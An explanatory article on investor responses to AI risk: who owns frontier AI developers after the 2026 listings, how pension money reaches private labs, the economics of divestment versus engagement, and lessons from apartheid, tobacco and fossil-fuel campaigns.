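# Investor responses to AI risk: divestment, engagement, voting and fiduciary duty

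## What investors own in AI and what they can do about it

Investor responses to AI risk are the steps that shareholders, pension funds, endowments and venture funds take when they think an AI company could do serious harm to their money or to other people. An investor can sell its shares because of what the company does (divestment), adopt a standing rule against buying them (exclusion), press the company's managers for change (engagement), vote at its annual meeting, or sue. Some investors deliberately keep their shares. Campaigners have already used most of these tools against tobacco companies, fossil fuel producers and others. Their use against AI companies is more recent, and the subject grew considerably in 2026, when two leading AI companies first sold shares to the public.

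### Who owns the developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Google (a subsidiary of Alphabet), Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Investors gain exposure to them in several ways.

Investors most commonly own a stake in AI through the ordinary stock market. Alphabet and Meta build frontier models, Microsoft and Amazon supply computing power and own stakes in other developers, and Nvidia sells the chips. All five are among the largest listed companies in the world, so anyone with a broad index fund, which holds every company on a published list in the list's proportions, owns a piece of each.

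Those shares also give investors indirect stakes in smaller AI labs. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported from the final prospectus in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. At the offering price, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Neither carries a vote. Amazon also has notes that would raise its share to 23.6% if it converted them all. Nvidia and Microsoft joined a $26 billion private placement at the same price, so a saver can now own part of Anthropic indirectly through four of the five big technology companies.

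Investors can also own a share of AI through venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies and backed the labs long before the public could. AI companies received half of all venture funding worldwide in 2025, about $202.3 billion and 75% more than the year before, according to Altiorem's *AI in your portfolio*, a summary of a briefing for institutional investors.

Since 2026 the public has been able to buy shares in two of the developers directly. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed on 12 June. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the general public) followed in November and raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic's market value on 3 December was $1.58 trillion, a little less than Meta's, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

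OpenAI was still a private company in early December 2026. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said an IPO at that point would be "ill-advised", while Anthropic planned to press ahead with its own, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave that timetable at a technology conference in November. By 1 December the timetable had narrowed to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

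### Pension money in the private labs

Pension funds routinely hold shares in the listed technology companies, but their stakes in the private labs are much harder to see. The most detailed attempt to trace those stakes is *Saving for the future or threatening the future*, which the Business and Human Rights Centre produced with the research group Empower and two investor advocacy groups, Open MIC and Heartland Initiative. The report found that at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, had invested in companies developing what the report calls high-risk AI. The funds' members include teachers, nurses, firefighters and university staff.

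The money usually goes through a partnership. A pension fund commits capital to a venture fund as a limited partner, supplying cash but taking little part in decisions. The venture firm, as general partner, picks the companies and typically puts in less than 5% of the money. So a teacher's pension contribution can pass through both funds before it reaches a lab, and the teacher will probably never see the lab's name on a statement.

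To build the list, the researchers first picked 32 companies that had developed, marketed or otherwise positioned generative AI for military or national security use, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral AI and the weapons maker Anduril. They then used Preqin, a commercial database of private investments, to count the funding rounds each investor had probably joined.

The study behind the figure of 182 uses "high-risk" to refer to military use, so it does not measure exposure to AI accidents or to loss of control over AI systems. It also does not show how much anyone invested. The accompanying FAQ, the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Are pensioners funding the militarisation of AI?*, explains that private markets do not disclose reliable amounts for each funding round. A fund with a tiny share of one venture partnership counts the same as a fund with a large stake. The criteria for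 including companies were also loose. Thinking Machines Lab is on the list because a senior adviser joined the US Army Reserve, and DeepSeek is there because of investigative reporting. Some of the investment links may also be out of date. The insurer Transamerica, which the study mentions as an investor, replied that it had sold its corporate venture portfolio in 2021.

In another sense, the number is far too low. Most of the 32 companies are private, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are not among them. A count of pension funds with money in any AI developer would have to include nearly every fund that owns a broad index of US shares. The study does show that many pension funds have a link to the private labs, and that few people between the saver and the lab are checking for human rights issues. When the Centre surveyed ten large venture funds and two startup accelerators, only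 one of the twelve said it looked into these issues before investing.

### Who gets to decide

Most shares involve three parties, which discussions of divestment often confuse. The legal owner is usually a fund. A fund manager chooses what the fund buys and, in most cases, how it votes. The beneficiary is the saver or future pensioner whose money is invested, and who receives the gains and bears the losses.

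For example, Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, reorganised in January 2026. Two subsidiaries now make the investment decisions for its US funds, each with its own team for stewardship (everything an investor does as an owner, including engagement and voting), according to Vanguard's *Illustrative beneficial ownership information*. Vanguard's parent company then filed more than a thousand notices that it was no longer the "beneficial owner" of the shares in those funds, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. In US securities law, a beneficial owner is whoever has the power to vote or sell a share, which is normally the manager and not the saver who benefits from the investment.

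A saver who objects to an AI company cannot order a fund to sell its shares in that company, and an index fund's manager cannot simply sell them either. The fund has promised its investors the return of a particular index, and a manager who dropped Alphabet would break that promise whenever Alphabet's shares moved differently from the rest of the index. In effect, the firm that writes the index rules chooses which companies the fund holds.

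The 2026 listings showed how much those rules matter. Ahead of the SpaceX offering, Nasdaq shortened the wait for large new companies to join its Nasdaq-100 index from three months to 15 trading days. SpaceX joined on 7 July, and Anthropic was due to follow on 21 December. According to press reports collected in *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (Parekh, 2026), funds with more than $800 billion track the index, and JPMorgan expected them to need over $12 billion of Anthropic shares. *Index Funds Are Being Forced to Buy SpaceX* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that index investors' holdings of SpaceX grew again after it joined, because of a quarterly recalculation in September on which they were not consulted.

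S&P Dow Jones Indices, by contrast, consulted on a shorter wait but kept its rule that a newly listed company must trade for at least 12 months before it can enter the S&P 500 (Veiga, 2026, *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs*). An S&P 500 fund therefore could not hold SpaceX or Anthropic directly in December 2026, but it did hold an indirect stake in Anthropic through its shares in Amazon and Alphabet.

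Savers and pension trustees still have some choices. A saver can leave the fund, or move to one whose index omits certain companies if the pension plan offers one. A large pension fund can ask a manager to track a custom index. Some managers also let savers express a view on votes. Vanguard (2026) describes its Investor Choice programme, which dates from 2023, as the largest of its kind for individuals. Limited partners in venture funds routinely negotiate fees and exclusion lists before they commit money.

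### Three different worries

People who object to owning AI companies may be worried about the holding itself, the rest of the portfolio, or the world. A remedy for one of these concerns can be useless for another.

As with any holding, an accident, a lawsuit, a new regulation or a scandal could make AI shares worth less. In early 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military use of its models, a step that can shut a company out of government contracts. An investor who feared more events like this could eliminate the risk to their holding by selling. But selling might not have been wise. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion at one point in 2026 and at $1.58 trillion in December, so any lasting damage from the designation is hard to see in the price.

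An AI company might prosper while imposing costs on everything else an investor owns. Altiorem summarises the argument that many AI risks are systemic, so an investor cannot escape them by diversifying. Cybercrime is a plausible example. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on people who had misused its Claude models for hacking and large-scale fraud. Banks, retailers and insurers pay for such crime, and an index fund owns them as well. Selling Anthropic would leave those holdings just as vulnerable. Very diversified investors, known as universal owners, therefore tend to talk about changing companies and regulations instead of selling their shares.

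An investor can also worry about AI's effect on the world, regardless of returns. In the same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. An investor who takes such estimates seriously would object to the company even if its shares tripled. Selling may ease that investor's conscience, but it reduces the danger only if it changes what the company does. Otherwise the shares pass to a new owner and the lab goes on training the same models.

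These worries can conflict. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. AI-related shares around the world fell the following Monday, Randall reported, as investors feared an industry-wide slowdown. Anyone worried about extinction had reason to welcome the essay, but it reduced the value of investors' AI holdings, at least that day. The stock analyst Gil Luria doubted that investors would mind much unless the companies really stopped buying computing power and training models, which suggests that investors might react badly to a developer that did.

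Campaigners often make all three arguments at once. The Business and Human Rights Centre warns pension funds about lawsuits and damaged reputations, calls them "universal investors" who depend on a stable society, and condemns the harm to civilians. It also concedes that defence stocks and AI firms with military business have done well in the short term, which for now weakens the financial case for divestment but not the moral one.

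### New shares, old shares and the available responses

A company receives money from investors when it sells new shares or debt in the primary market. It receives nothing when investors trade its existing shares with each other in the secondary market.

An IPO can involve both kinds of share. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary version of its prospectus, that it is selling some shares, that existing stockholders are selling others, and that it will get no proceeds from the stockholders' sales. Once trading began, every ordinary purchase was secondary. An investor who bought at the closing price of $121.04 on 3 December paid another investor, not Anthropic.

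When investors hold back from buying new shares in the primary market, the company notices at once, whatever their reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut the request to at most $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had expected, EconoTimes reported. EconoTimes did not link the shortfall to safety. Much of the pension money in venture funds also goes into new shares, since startups mostly raise money by issuing them.

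Investors combine several kinds of response. In 2026 SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed letters urging pension funds to be cautious about the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings, a letter to Nvidia's board, complaints to the US securities regulator, and shareholder proposals (resolutions that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting) at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. In the four proposals, shareholders ask what return the companies earn on their AI spending, so the proposals address worries about the holding's financial performance. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon each received 12 shareholder proposals on any topic in 2026, more than any other company in the S&P 500, according to Freshfields' *Trends and updates from the 2026 proxy season*.

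| Response | What it costs the investor | How it might change the company |
|---|---|---|
| Sell existing shares | Any later gains, trading costs, and the right to vote | Enough sellers could lower the share price and so raise the cost of capital, the return investors demand for funding the company; a public sale may also hurt its reputation |
| Refuse new shares or debt | Any later gains, and perhaps a place in a venture firm's next fund | The company raises less money or gets worse terms, unless others step in |
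| Engage | Staff time, often over years, while the investor stays exposed to losses | Managers may be persuaded, or may want to avoid a public dispute |
| Vote | Little beyond research, though filing a proposal takes more work | A large vote embarrasses directors, but most US proposals are advisory and founders may control the outcome |
| Sue | Legal fees and years of delay; some companies restrict shareholder lawsuits | Damages, a settlement or a court order can force changes or bring documents to light |
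| Keep on purpose | Continued exposure to losses and to criticism | None by itself; the investor keeps a vote and can spend any gains on reducing the harm |

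## How selling shares could change a company

Selling a company's shares can affect what it does, but only indirectly, because the company receives nothing when investors trade its existing shares. A customer boycott, by contrast, reduces a company's revenue if nobody replaces the customers who leave. The finance professors Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier call the comparison between the two a "false analogy".

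Selling shares could change a company if the new owners pressed managers harder than the old ones had. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, think this is unlikely, because someone who sells on ethical grounds probably cares more about the company's conduct than the buyer does.

Most arguments for divestment rely on the cost of capital. When some investors sell, the others have to hold more of the company. That exposes them to more risk, so they want a higher return. The share price falls until the shares offer that return. The company then raises less money from each new share it sells, and a project needs a higher expected profit to be worth funding. Its managers cancel some projects or change their behaviour so that the sellers will come back.

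### Where the chain can break

Selling shares lowers their price only if other investors need a lower price to buy them. A trader who sees shares fall for reasons unrelated to profits has a good reason to buy them. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier add a large trader of this kind to one version of their model. The trader buys half of the shares that the ethical investor leaves on the market, which offsets part of the fall in price. Buyers also need only a small discount if the shares behave much like others they already own.

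A lower share price then has to matter to the company. A company that funds its projects from profits can ignore the price for years, and if it is buying back its own shares, it pays less for them.

Managers also have to care about the share price. Davies and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, argue that a low price influences a chief executive only if the executive's pay depends on prices in the near future. When investors' ethical objections lower a share's price, its later returns are higher, so an executive paid on long-term prices may lose nothing.

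Sales can also influence managers without moving the share price much. *Does Money Talk?*, a study of how investors' exits affect companies' environmental and social policies, starts from the conjecture that a few exits after a scandal make managers fear that more investors will leave after the next one. Davies and Van Wesep acknowledge that a divestment campaign stigmatises its targets and that social pressure can work as well as financial pressure, but they leave social pressure out of their analysis. Models of the cost of capital generally leave it out too, so a small estimated effect from one of them is evidence only against selling as a way to apply financial pressure.

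### How much extra return investors demand

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, built the standard model of how divestment could change companies through their share prices. Green investors refuse to own polluting companies, which leaves fewer investors to share the risk of owning them, so their share prices fall. A polluter can win green investors back by paying to clean up, and does so if the gain in its share price exceeds the cost. With parameters the authors considered realistic, green investors had to control more than 20% of funds before any polluter reformed. Evidence at the time suggested they controlled at most 10%.

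A version with two risky assets, the company and the rest of the stock market, shows where such thresholds come from. Investors can also put money somewhere safe, such as government bonds.

Suppose the company makes up 2% of the market. If everyone is willing to own it, it takes up 2% of a typical stock portfolio. If the owners of 10% of all wealth refuse, the other 90% must hold every share, and the company takes up 2.22% of their portfolios. In general, if w is the company's share of the market and q is the share of wealth that excludes it, the company takes up an extra w × q/(1−q) of the remaining investors' portfolios.

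How much they mind depends on how risky the company is. Its volatility, σ, measures how widely its returns vary, and risk rises with the square of that number. But the investors can offset part of the extra risk. Because the company's shares tend to rise and fall with other stocks, they can hold a little less of those other stocks, which the excluders are happy to buy instead. They cannot offset the part of the company's movements that is unrelated to the rest of the market. That part is σ² × (1−ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the company and other stocks. Multiplying by γ, a measure of how strongly investors dislike risk, gives the extra return they demand:

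**extra return = γ × q/(1−q) × w × σ² × (1−ρ²)**

With γ = 3, q = 10%, σ = 25% and ρ = 0.8, a company with 2% of the market must offer an expected annual return about 0.015 percentage points higher (3 × 0.111 × 0.02 × 0.0625 × 0.36). If investors had expected 8%, they would now want 8.015%. For a group of companies with 30% of the market, closer to the target of a campaign against the whole AI sector, the increase would be about 0.23 points with the same inputs.

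The table converts these returns into prices for a company whose payouts grow at a constant rate forever. The company's value is next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors require and that growth rate. The table assumes this gap starts at 5 percentage points.

| Share of wealth that excludes | Extra return, 2% of market | Fall in price | Extra return, 30% of market | Fall in price |
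|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.003 points | under 0.1% | 0.04 points | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.015 points | 0.3% | 0.23 points | 4.3% |
| 20% | 0.034 points | 0.7% | 0.51 points | 9.2% |
| 50% | 0.135 points | 2.6% | 2.03 points | 29% |

If the share of wealth that refuses to own the shares rises from 10% to 50%, the extra return is multiplied by nine, because fewer investors have to hold more unwanted shares. If half of all wealth refused to own the AI sector, AI companies would find it much more expensive to raise money, but if it avoided only one large company, that company's share price would fall by less than 3%. Many technology stocks move that much in an ordinary week.

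The formula assumes that investors dislike risk equally, agree about the company's prospects, and can borrow or lend at a safe rate that the sales do not affect. It also assumes that the company's plans stay the same while the price adjusts, and that investors who do not exclude the company have no objection to it and will buy more shares when the price drops. Index funds will not do this. If they held half of all wealth and excluders held 10%, the remaining 40% would have to absorb everything the excluders sold. The extra return in the 30% case would then be about 0.51 percentage points instead of 0.23. So the simple formula probably understates the effect in a market with a lot of index investing, though not by enough to make small campaigns powerful.

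### Does the best-known estimate apply to AI?

Berk and van Binsbergen put real numbers into a formula with similar inputs. They estimate that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth and target about a quarter of firms. Powell (2026), in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, an article for investors on this research, gives the correlation between the targeted and untargeted groups as 0.93. The resulting change in the cost of capital is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. With those inputs, a γ of 3 and a volatility of 15%, the two-asset formula gives almost the same answer, 0.47 basis points. Powell reports that 84% of investors would have to exclude the targeted firms for the effect to reach one percentage point.

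The high correlation is a major reason that selling shares has little effect. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that it makes some investors willing to hold more of the unpopular stocks "for almost no inducement".

Berk and van Binsbergen also tested the prediction by looking at share prices when a change in a company's social or environmental status caused it to enter or leave the FTSE USA 4 Good index. The world's largest social index fund tracks this index. They found little effect, but this only weakly supports the prediction. Powell notes that the estimates were so imprecise that there was close to a 50% chance of getting the direction wrong. The test could not have detected an effect of half a basis point, and it cannot rule out one several times larger.

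Other researchers find that polluting companies pay more for capital. *Asset returns as carbon taxes* (Chittaro, Piazzesi and colleagues, 2026) summarises estimates of this premium as usually no more than a couple of percentage points, which is modest but hundreds of times what Berk and van Binsbergen calculate. Part of the premium may compensate investors for the risk of future climate laws rather than result from ethical selling. Expected returns are also hard to measure while investors are still moving into green stocks, because their buying temporarily raises those stocks' returns.

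The effect could be larger for AI companies. Berk and van Binsbergen's two groups are broad, diversified portfolios, which naturally move together. AI companies share risks that a supermarket chain does not face, such as a collapse in demand for computing power, so their shares could be less correlated with other stocks. They may also be more volatile, and doubling the volatility quadruples the extra return.

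But the extra return still depends on how many investors exclude AI, and few do. Suppose investors with 2% of wealth did, which is generous. If AI companies made up 30% of the market, with a volatility of 25% and a correlation of 0.8, the extra return would be 0.04 percentage points. Raising the volatility to 40% and cutting the correlation to 0.6 gives 0.19. These figures are roughly 10 and 40 times the published estimate, and a company planning a data centre might notice the larger one. However, AI's large share of the market, which makes exclusion more powerful, also makes it less likely to spread. A pension fund can drop a company that makes up 2% of the market with little effect on its returns, but dropping 30% of the market is a large bet that few trustees would want to defend if technology stocks then had a good year.

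Even very widespread exclusion might achieve less than the formula suggests. Chittaro and colleagues model an economy in which investors dislike owning companies with high emissions. If all investors felt this way strongly enough, companies would behave as they would under a carbon tax of $100 a ton. If investors with only 98% of wealth felt this way, emissions would fall by half as much, because these investors would move into the cleanest companies and leave the dirtiest ones to investors who don't care about emissions. The dirtiest companies include power companies that could easily have cut their emissions.

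That looks inconsistent with the two-asset formula, which predicts an enormous effect when 98% of wealth excludes a company. But the formula's effect comes entirely from risk, whereas future payoffs are certain in the baseline model of Chittaro and colleagues, so an indifferent investor can put everything into dirty companies without asking for extra return. The actual effect depends on how much risk the remaining investors will concentrate in their portfolios, and AI enthusiasts have shown that they will concentrate quite a lot.

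### What companies do when capital costs more

If selling shares raises a company's cost of capital, its owners will want it to invest less overall and may want it to invest in different things. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that polluters respond to a higher cost of capital by polluting more per dollar of sales.

Their explanation is about when projects pay off. Suppose a cement company is choosing between two projects, each worth $100 million when investors require a 10% return. The dirty one pays $10 million a year forever. The clean one needs new equipment, so it pays only $5 million in its first year, but its payments grow by 5% a year. If the required return rises to 11%, the dirty project is worth $91 million and the clean one $83 million. The company now prefers the dirty project, although only the required return has changed.

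To test this, Hartzmark and Shue used data on US-listed companies from 2002 to 2020. They measured each company's greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, counting emissions from its own equipment and from producing the energy it bought. Each year they sorted companies into five groups by the previous year's figure, calling the dirtiest fifth brown and the cleanest fifth green. They then looked at how emissions changed after a company's capital became cheaper or more expensive.

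A rise of one percentage point in a brown company's cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of revenue. When a brown company got into financial distress, the increase was about 40 to 75 tonnes, according to the 2024 version of the paper. Green companies emitted only about 5 tonnes per million dollars on average, and their emissions hardly rose or fell in response.

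Becoming cleaner might lower a company's cost of capital, rather than the other way round. To check this, Hartzmark and Shue repeated the test using the average cost of capital of the other companies in the industry, which one company's emissions should barely affect. They also used changes in investors' demand for dividends. When that demand rises, capital becomes cheaper for companies that pay high dividends, whatever they emit. Both tests found an effect in the same direction as the original. The changes in emissions after good or bad stock returns were larger after five years than after one, so a temporary drop in sales probably does not explain the result.

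The finding has limits as a case against divestment. Hartzmark and Shue studied changes in the cost of capital in general rather than those caused by ethical investors, and they assume that companies react to both in the same way. The effect is also small compared with existing emissions. In the 2026 version, Powell puts the average brown company's emissions at 1,309 tonnes per million dollars of sales, so an extra 6.2 tonnes is an increase of about 0.5%. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right that selling moves the cost of capital by 0.0044 points, the resulting increase is less than 0.03 tonnes, too little to do serious harm.

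Higher emissions per dollar don't necessarily mean higher total emissions, because a company that pays enough for capital will shrink and eventually close. Hartzmark and Shue accept that raising a polluter's cost of capital makes sense for investors who only want less of its product.

AI investors can disagree about aims in the same way. Some want labs to build fewer frontier models or to build them more slowly, and they would count it a success if a lab had less money, even if it became more careless. Others expect the technology to arrive anyway and want it built more carefully. They should worry that a lab short of cash would cut safety research, which brings in little short-term revenue, and release products early to please its remaining investors.

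But selling shares could also affect an AI lab differently from a cement company. The cement company's harmful project is the quick and cheap one, while the AI project that worries people most is often the next, larger model, which costs billions of dollars before it earns anything. A higher cost of capital strongly discourages that kind of investment. Hartzmark and Shue measured greenhouse gases, so their results cannot settle which effect would be stronger in an AI company.

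### Holding the better companies in a bad industry

If withholding money from a company can backfire, an investor might reward it instead. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2024) compares the two approaches in a model with one harmful company and one large investor who cares about both profit and harm. The company's manager can take a corrective step that reduces the harm per unit of output but lowers the company's value. The company also wants to raise money to expand, which would increase both its profits and the harm.

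The investor can exclude the company whatever it does, which keeps the share price low and limits the expansion but gives the manager no reason to take the corrective step. Or the investor can promise to buy more shares if the manager takes that step. The higher share price then rewards the manager but also helps a harmful company grow. The 2023 version of the paper compares exclusion to paying a manager a flat salary, which is cheap but provides no incentive.

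Whether exclusion or conditional investment reduces harm more depends mainly on how much good the corrective step does. Edmans and colleagues suggest exclusion for controversial weapons, which manufacturers can do little to make less harmful, and conditional investment for fossil fuels, where companies can develop clean energy.

How an investor should treat AI depends on whether they think precautions can make it safe enough. Someone who thinks any more powerful model would be too dangerous, however carefully a lab built it, should treat AI like the weapons. An investor who thinks that outside testing, better security or a delayed launch would greatly reduce the danger has a reason to reward the labs that adopt these measures.

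A promise to buy a company's shares if it reforms works only if managers believe it, and the most worried investors can find it difficult to convince them. Once the company has reformed, buying its shares only helps it expand, so an investor who cares solely about harm would rather break the promise. A manager who expects this will not reform. An investor who also wants profits will buy the shares anyway, so managers can believe the promise. According to the paper's current abstract, reform happens only if the investor's social concern is neither too weak nor too strong. Investors who thought AI might kill everyone would have trouble persuading a lab that they would buy its shares if it reformed.

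The investor must also be able to tell whether the company has reformed. In the 2023 and 2024 versions, better disclosure makes conditional investment easier, because investors can offer a smaller reward when they can see whether the company has reformed. According to the current abstract, disclosure can also backfire, because it makes the share price reflect the cost of reform more fully, which discourages a manager who cares about the price. Disclosure alone is therefore not a safe substitute for an investor who is ready to pay for better conduct.

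Some climate research supports rewarding companies, or at least choosing among them. Powell describes an illustration from the 2026 version of Hartzmark and Shue's paper, in which a brown and a green company each sell $35 billion of goods a year and investors make the brown one pay one percentage point more for capital. If the two are in different industries, total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes. Customers cannot replace cement with software, so the cement company sells almost as much as before, and its production gets dirtier. If the two compete in the same industry, customers switch to the cleaner one and emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes. Both changes are tiny compared with the brown company's 46 million tonnes a year, and the second depends on customers being able to switch suppliers. AI customers often can, since several developers sell similar models, so a lab that paid more for capital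 could lose business to a rival. Whether that helped would depend on whether the rival was safer.

Chittaro and colleagues find a larger role for rewards. In their model, investors with 2% of wealth can achieve about a quarter of the effect of a $100 carbon tax if they accept lower returns to subsidise electricity companies, which can change fuels relatively easily. A small group has much more influence when it offers cheap capital to companies that can change than when it withholds capital that others will supply. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) similarly concludes that favouring some companies over others can help when investors choose them by how much they can improve.

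### Alphabet and a lab that needs money

Divestment matters less to a company with plenty of cash, such as Alphabet, which can pay for much of its AI work from its advertising profits. Nobody outside the company has to approve that spending, and its managers can easily tolerate a slightly lower share price. In theory they should still respond to a higher cost of capital, because shareholders could take those profits as dividends and invest them elsewhere.

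A lab that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money from investors. Its value also depends on profits many years away, which makes it more sensitive to the return that investors require. In the earlier example, raising the required return by 0.23 percentage points cut a company's price by 4.3%. If investors expected faster growth, so that the gap between the required return and the growth rate was 2 percentage points instead of 5, the same increase would cut the price by about 10%.

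Even that would not stop a lab from raising money. The $20 billion that OpenAI was seeking in September 2026 amounted to about 1.6% of the company at its target valuation. At a valuation 10% lower, it would have to sell about 1.8% to raise the same amount. Because the company is worth so much, it could still buy the same chips and train the same model, though its owners would dislike the drop in value.

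The amount of money investors offer can matter more than the price, and OpenAI had already scaled back its request for lack of demand. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little because other investors will fund it instead. That is convincing for an ordinary company, but fewer investors can supply tens of billions of dollars at a time, and if one or two withdrew, their money might be hard to replace. By the same reasoning, they think investors do more good by funding valuable projects that lose money, because nobody else will. For someone worried about AI, that could mean paying for safety work with no obvious customer.

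In the 2023 version of their model, Edmans and colleagues find that exclusion becomes more effective relative to conditional investment as a company's need for new money grows, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the company will be so large after it expands that improving its behaviour is worth more than making it slightly smaller. They expect the same to hold for bank loans and for venture capital, where an investor can set conditions before the company gets the money.

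## What past divestment campaigns achieved

Supporters and critics of divestment often cite the same two cases, South Africa and tobacco, as proof for their side, but they are usually measuring different effects. A campaign can lower a company's share price, make it harder for the company to raise money, change its conduct, or change the law and public opinion, and any of these can happen without the others. Large American companies left South Africa during the campaign against apartheid although their share prices had barely reacted. Tobacco shares were cheap for decades, but the companies kept selling cigarettes.

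### South Africa

In the 1980s, students, churches and city governments in the United States pressed investors to sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa. They hoped the companies would leave and that the loss would hurt the apartheid government.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined share prices around announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and companies' decisions to leave South Africa. The announcements had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, note that the study also found some weak evidence that institutions bought more of a company's shares once it had left. If so, ethical investors did come back to companies that reformed,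 as the theory of divestment predicts.

Teoh and colleagues attribute the lack of a price effect to how little business these companies did in South Africa. If a company earns 1% of its profits in a country, losing those profits should lower its value by about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's price movement. Their result is therefore weak evidence about campaigns against a company's main business.

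The South African divestment campaign looks more successful when judged by what companies did. In *Financing Our Final Hour*, a chapter on how investors could reduce the risk of global catastrophes, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) credit student protests with forcing IBM, Ford, General Motors and others to withdraw. The protests were probably only one cause, because the companies also faced a weak South African economy and American cities that refused to buy from them. Withdrawal did not always end the business. General Motors sold its South African operation to local managers, who went on building cars.

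Bankers and governments probably hurt South Africa more than shareholders did. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The borrowers had to find new money immediately, which a company doesn't have to do when its shareholders sell. The currency fell sharply, and the government suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. The next year the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and imposed sanctions, including a ban on new American investment.

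The banks had commercial reasons to leave, since unrest was spreading and the government had declared a state of emergency. So campaigners cannot take credit for the whole debt crisis. But they helped make apartheid an issue in American politics. That may have made sanctions more likely, though it is hard to establish by how much.

### Tobacco and other "sin" stocks

Tobacco is a better test of whether avoiding shares lowers their price, because cigarettes are most of what a tobacco company sells. Hong and Kacperczyk compared US-listed tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies, which they called "sin" companies, with similar companies in related industries. Between 1980 and 2006, institutions held about 23% of the sin companies' shares and about 28% of the others'. Mutual funds and independent advisers, including hedge funds, held as much of the sin companies as of the others. The gap came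 from institutions more exposed to public criticism, such as pension funds and universities.

After adjusting for four known patterns in stock returns, Hong and Kacperczyk found that the sin stocks returned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than the comparison stocks from 1965 to 2006, or roughly 3 percentage points a year. Investors also valued the sin stocks 15% to 20% lower relative to measures such as the book value of their assets. If avoidance by institutions caused all of this, it has a far larger effect than Berk and van Binsbergen calculate, since the extra return is about 700 times their estimate for socially conscious investing.

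But investors had other reasons to want a higher return from these companies. Lawsuits could have bankrupted the tobacco industry, and its settlement with American states in the late 1990s may have been better for shareholders than they expected. Hong and Kacperczyk acknowledge both problems. When they left tobacco out, alcohol and gambling stocks still outperformed by 0.21 percentage points a month, though they concede that gambling companies may also have been lucky.

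Later researchers found a different explanation for sin stocks' high returns. Shares in profitable companies that invest cautiously tend to earn higher returns, whatever the companies sell. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, concluded that sin stocks performed as their profitability, investment and other standard characteristics would predict. Swedroe, in *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*, describes a similar result from Richey, who found that vice stocks had an unexplained return of 2.5% to 2.9% a year in older models, but only 0.1% in a model that included profitability and investment.

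Luo and Balvers (2015) argue in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk* that investors earn a "boycott risk premium" for holding stocks that other investors shun, and that neither lawsuits nor the difficulty of trading the shares can readily explain it.

Both sides could be partly right. If investors charge a cigarette company more for capital, it should invest less and choose only its most profitable projects. Exclusion would then cause the high profits and low investment that seem to explain the premium without it. But tobacco companies have other reasons to be profitable and cautious. Their customers are addicted, sales in rich countries are falling, and advertising bans make it hard for new brands to compete. The premium caused by exclusion could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 3% a year, and the later studies make the lower end more likely.

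Sin companies also relied more on debt than similar companies did. Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that this is because outsiders find it harder to see who lends to a company than who owns its shares. An endowment that sells its tobacco shares but keeps a broad bond fund may still be financing the industry.

Tobacco companies changed little in response to investors. Before Harvard sold its tobacco shares, it wrote to the companies about the ethics of their business. They did not reply or disputed the evidence that smoking caused disease, according to the World Economic Forum's *The responsible investor's guide to climate change* (2015). Campaigners have targeted tobacco since the 1980s, and Kemp and colleagues note that the industry is still profitable and popular with fund managers.

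### Fossil fuels

The campaign against fossil fuels, which began at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania in 2011, is by far the largest. *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023) reports that the number of institutions that had joined grew from 181 in 2014 to 1,591 in 2023. Campaigners often quote the institutions' combined wealth, which was $40.43 trillion in 2022. That figure covers everything the institutions own, so it is far larger than the value of the shares they sold. Some institutions had promised only to avoid coal.

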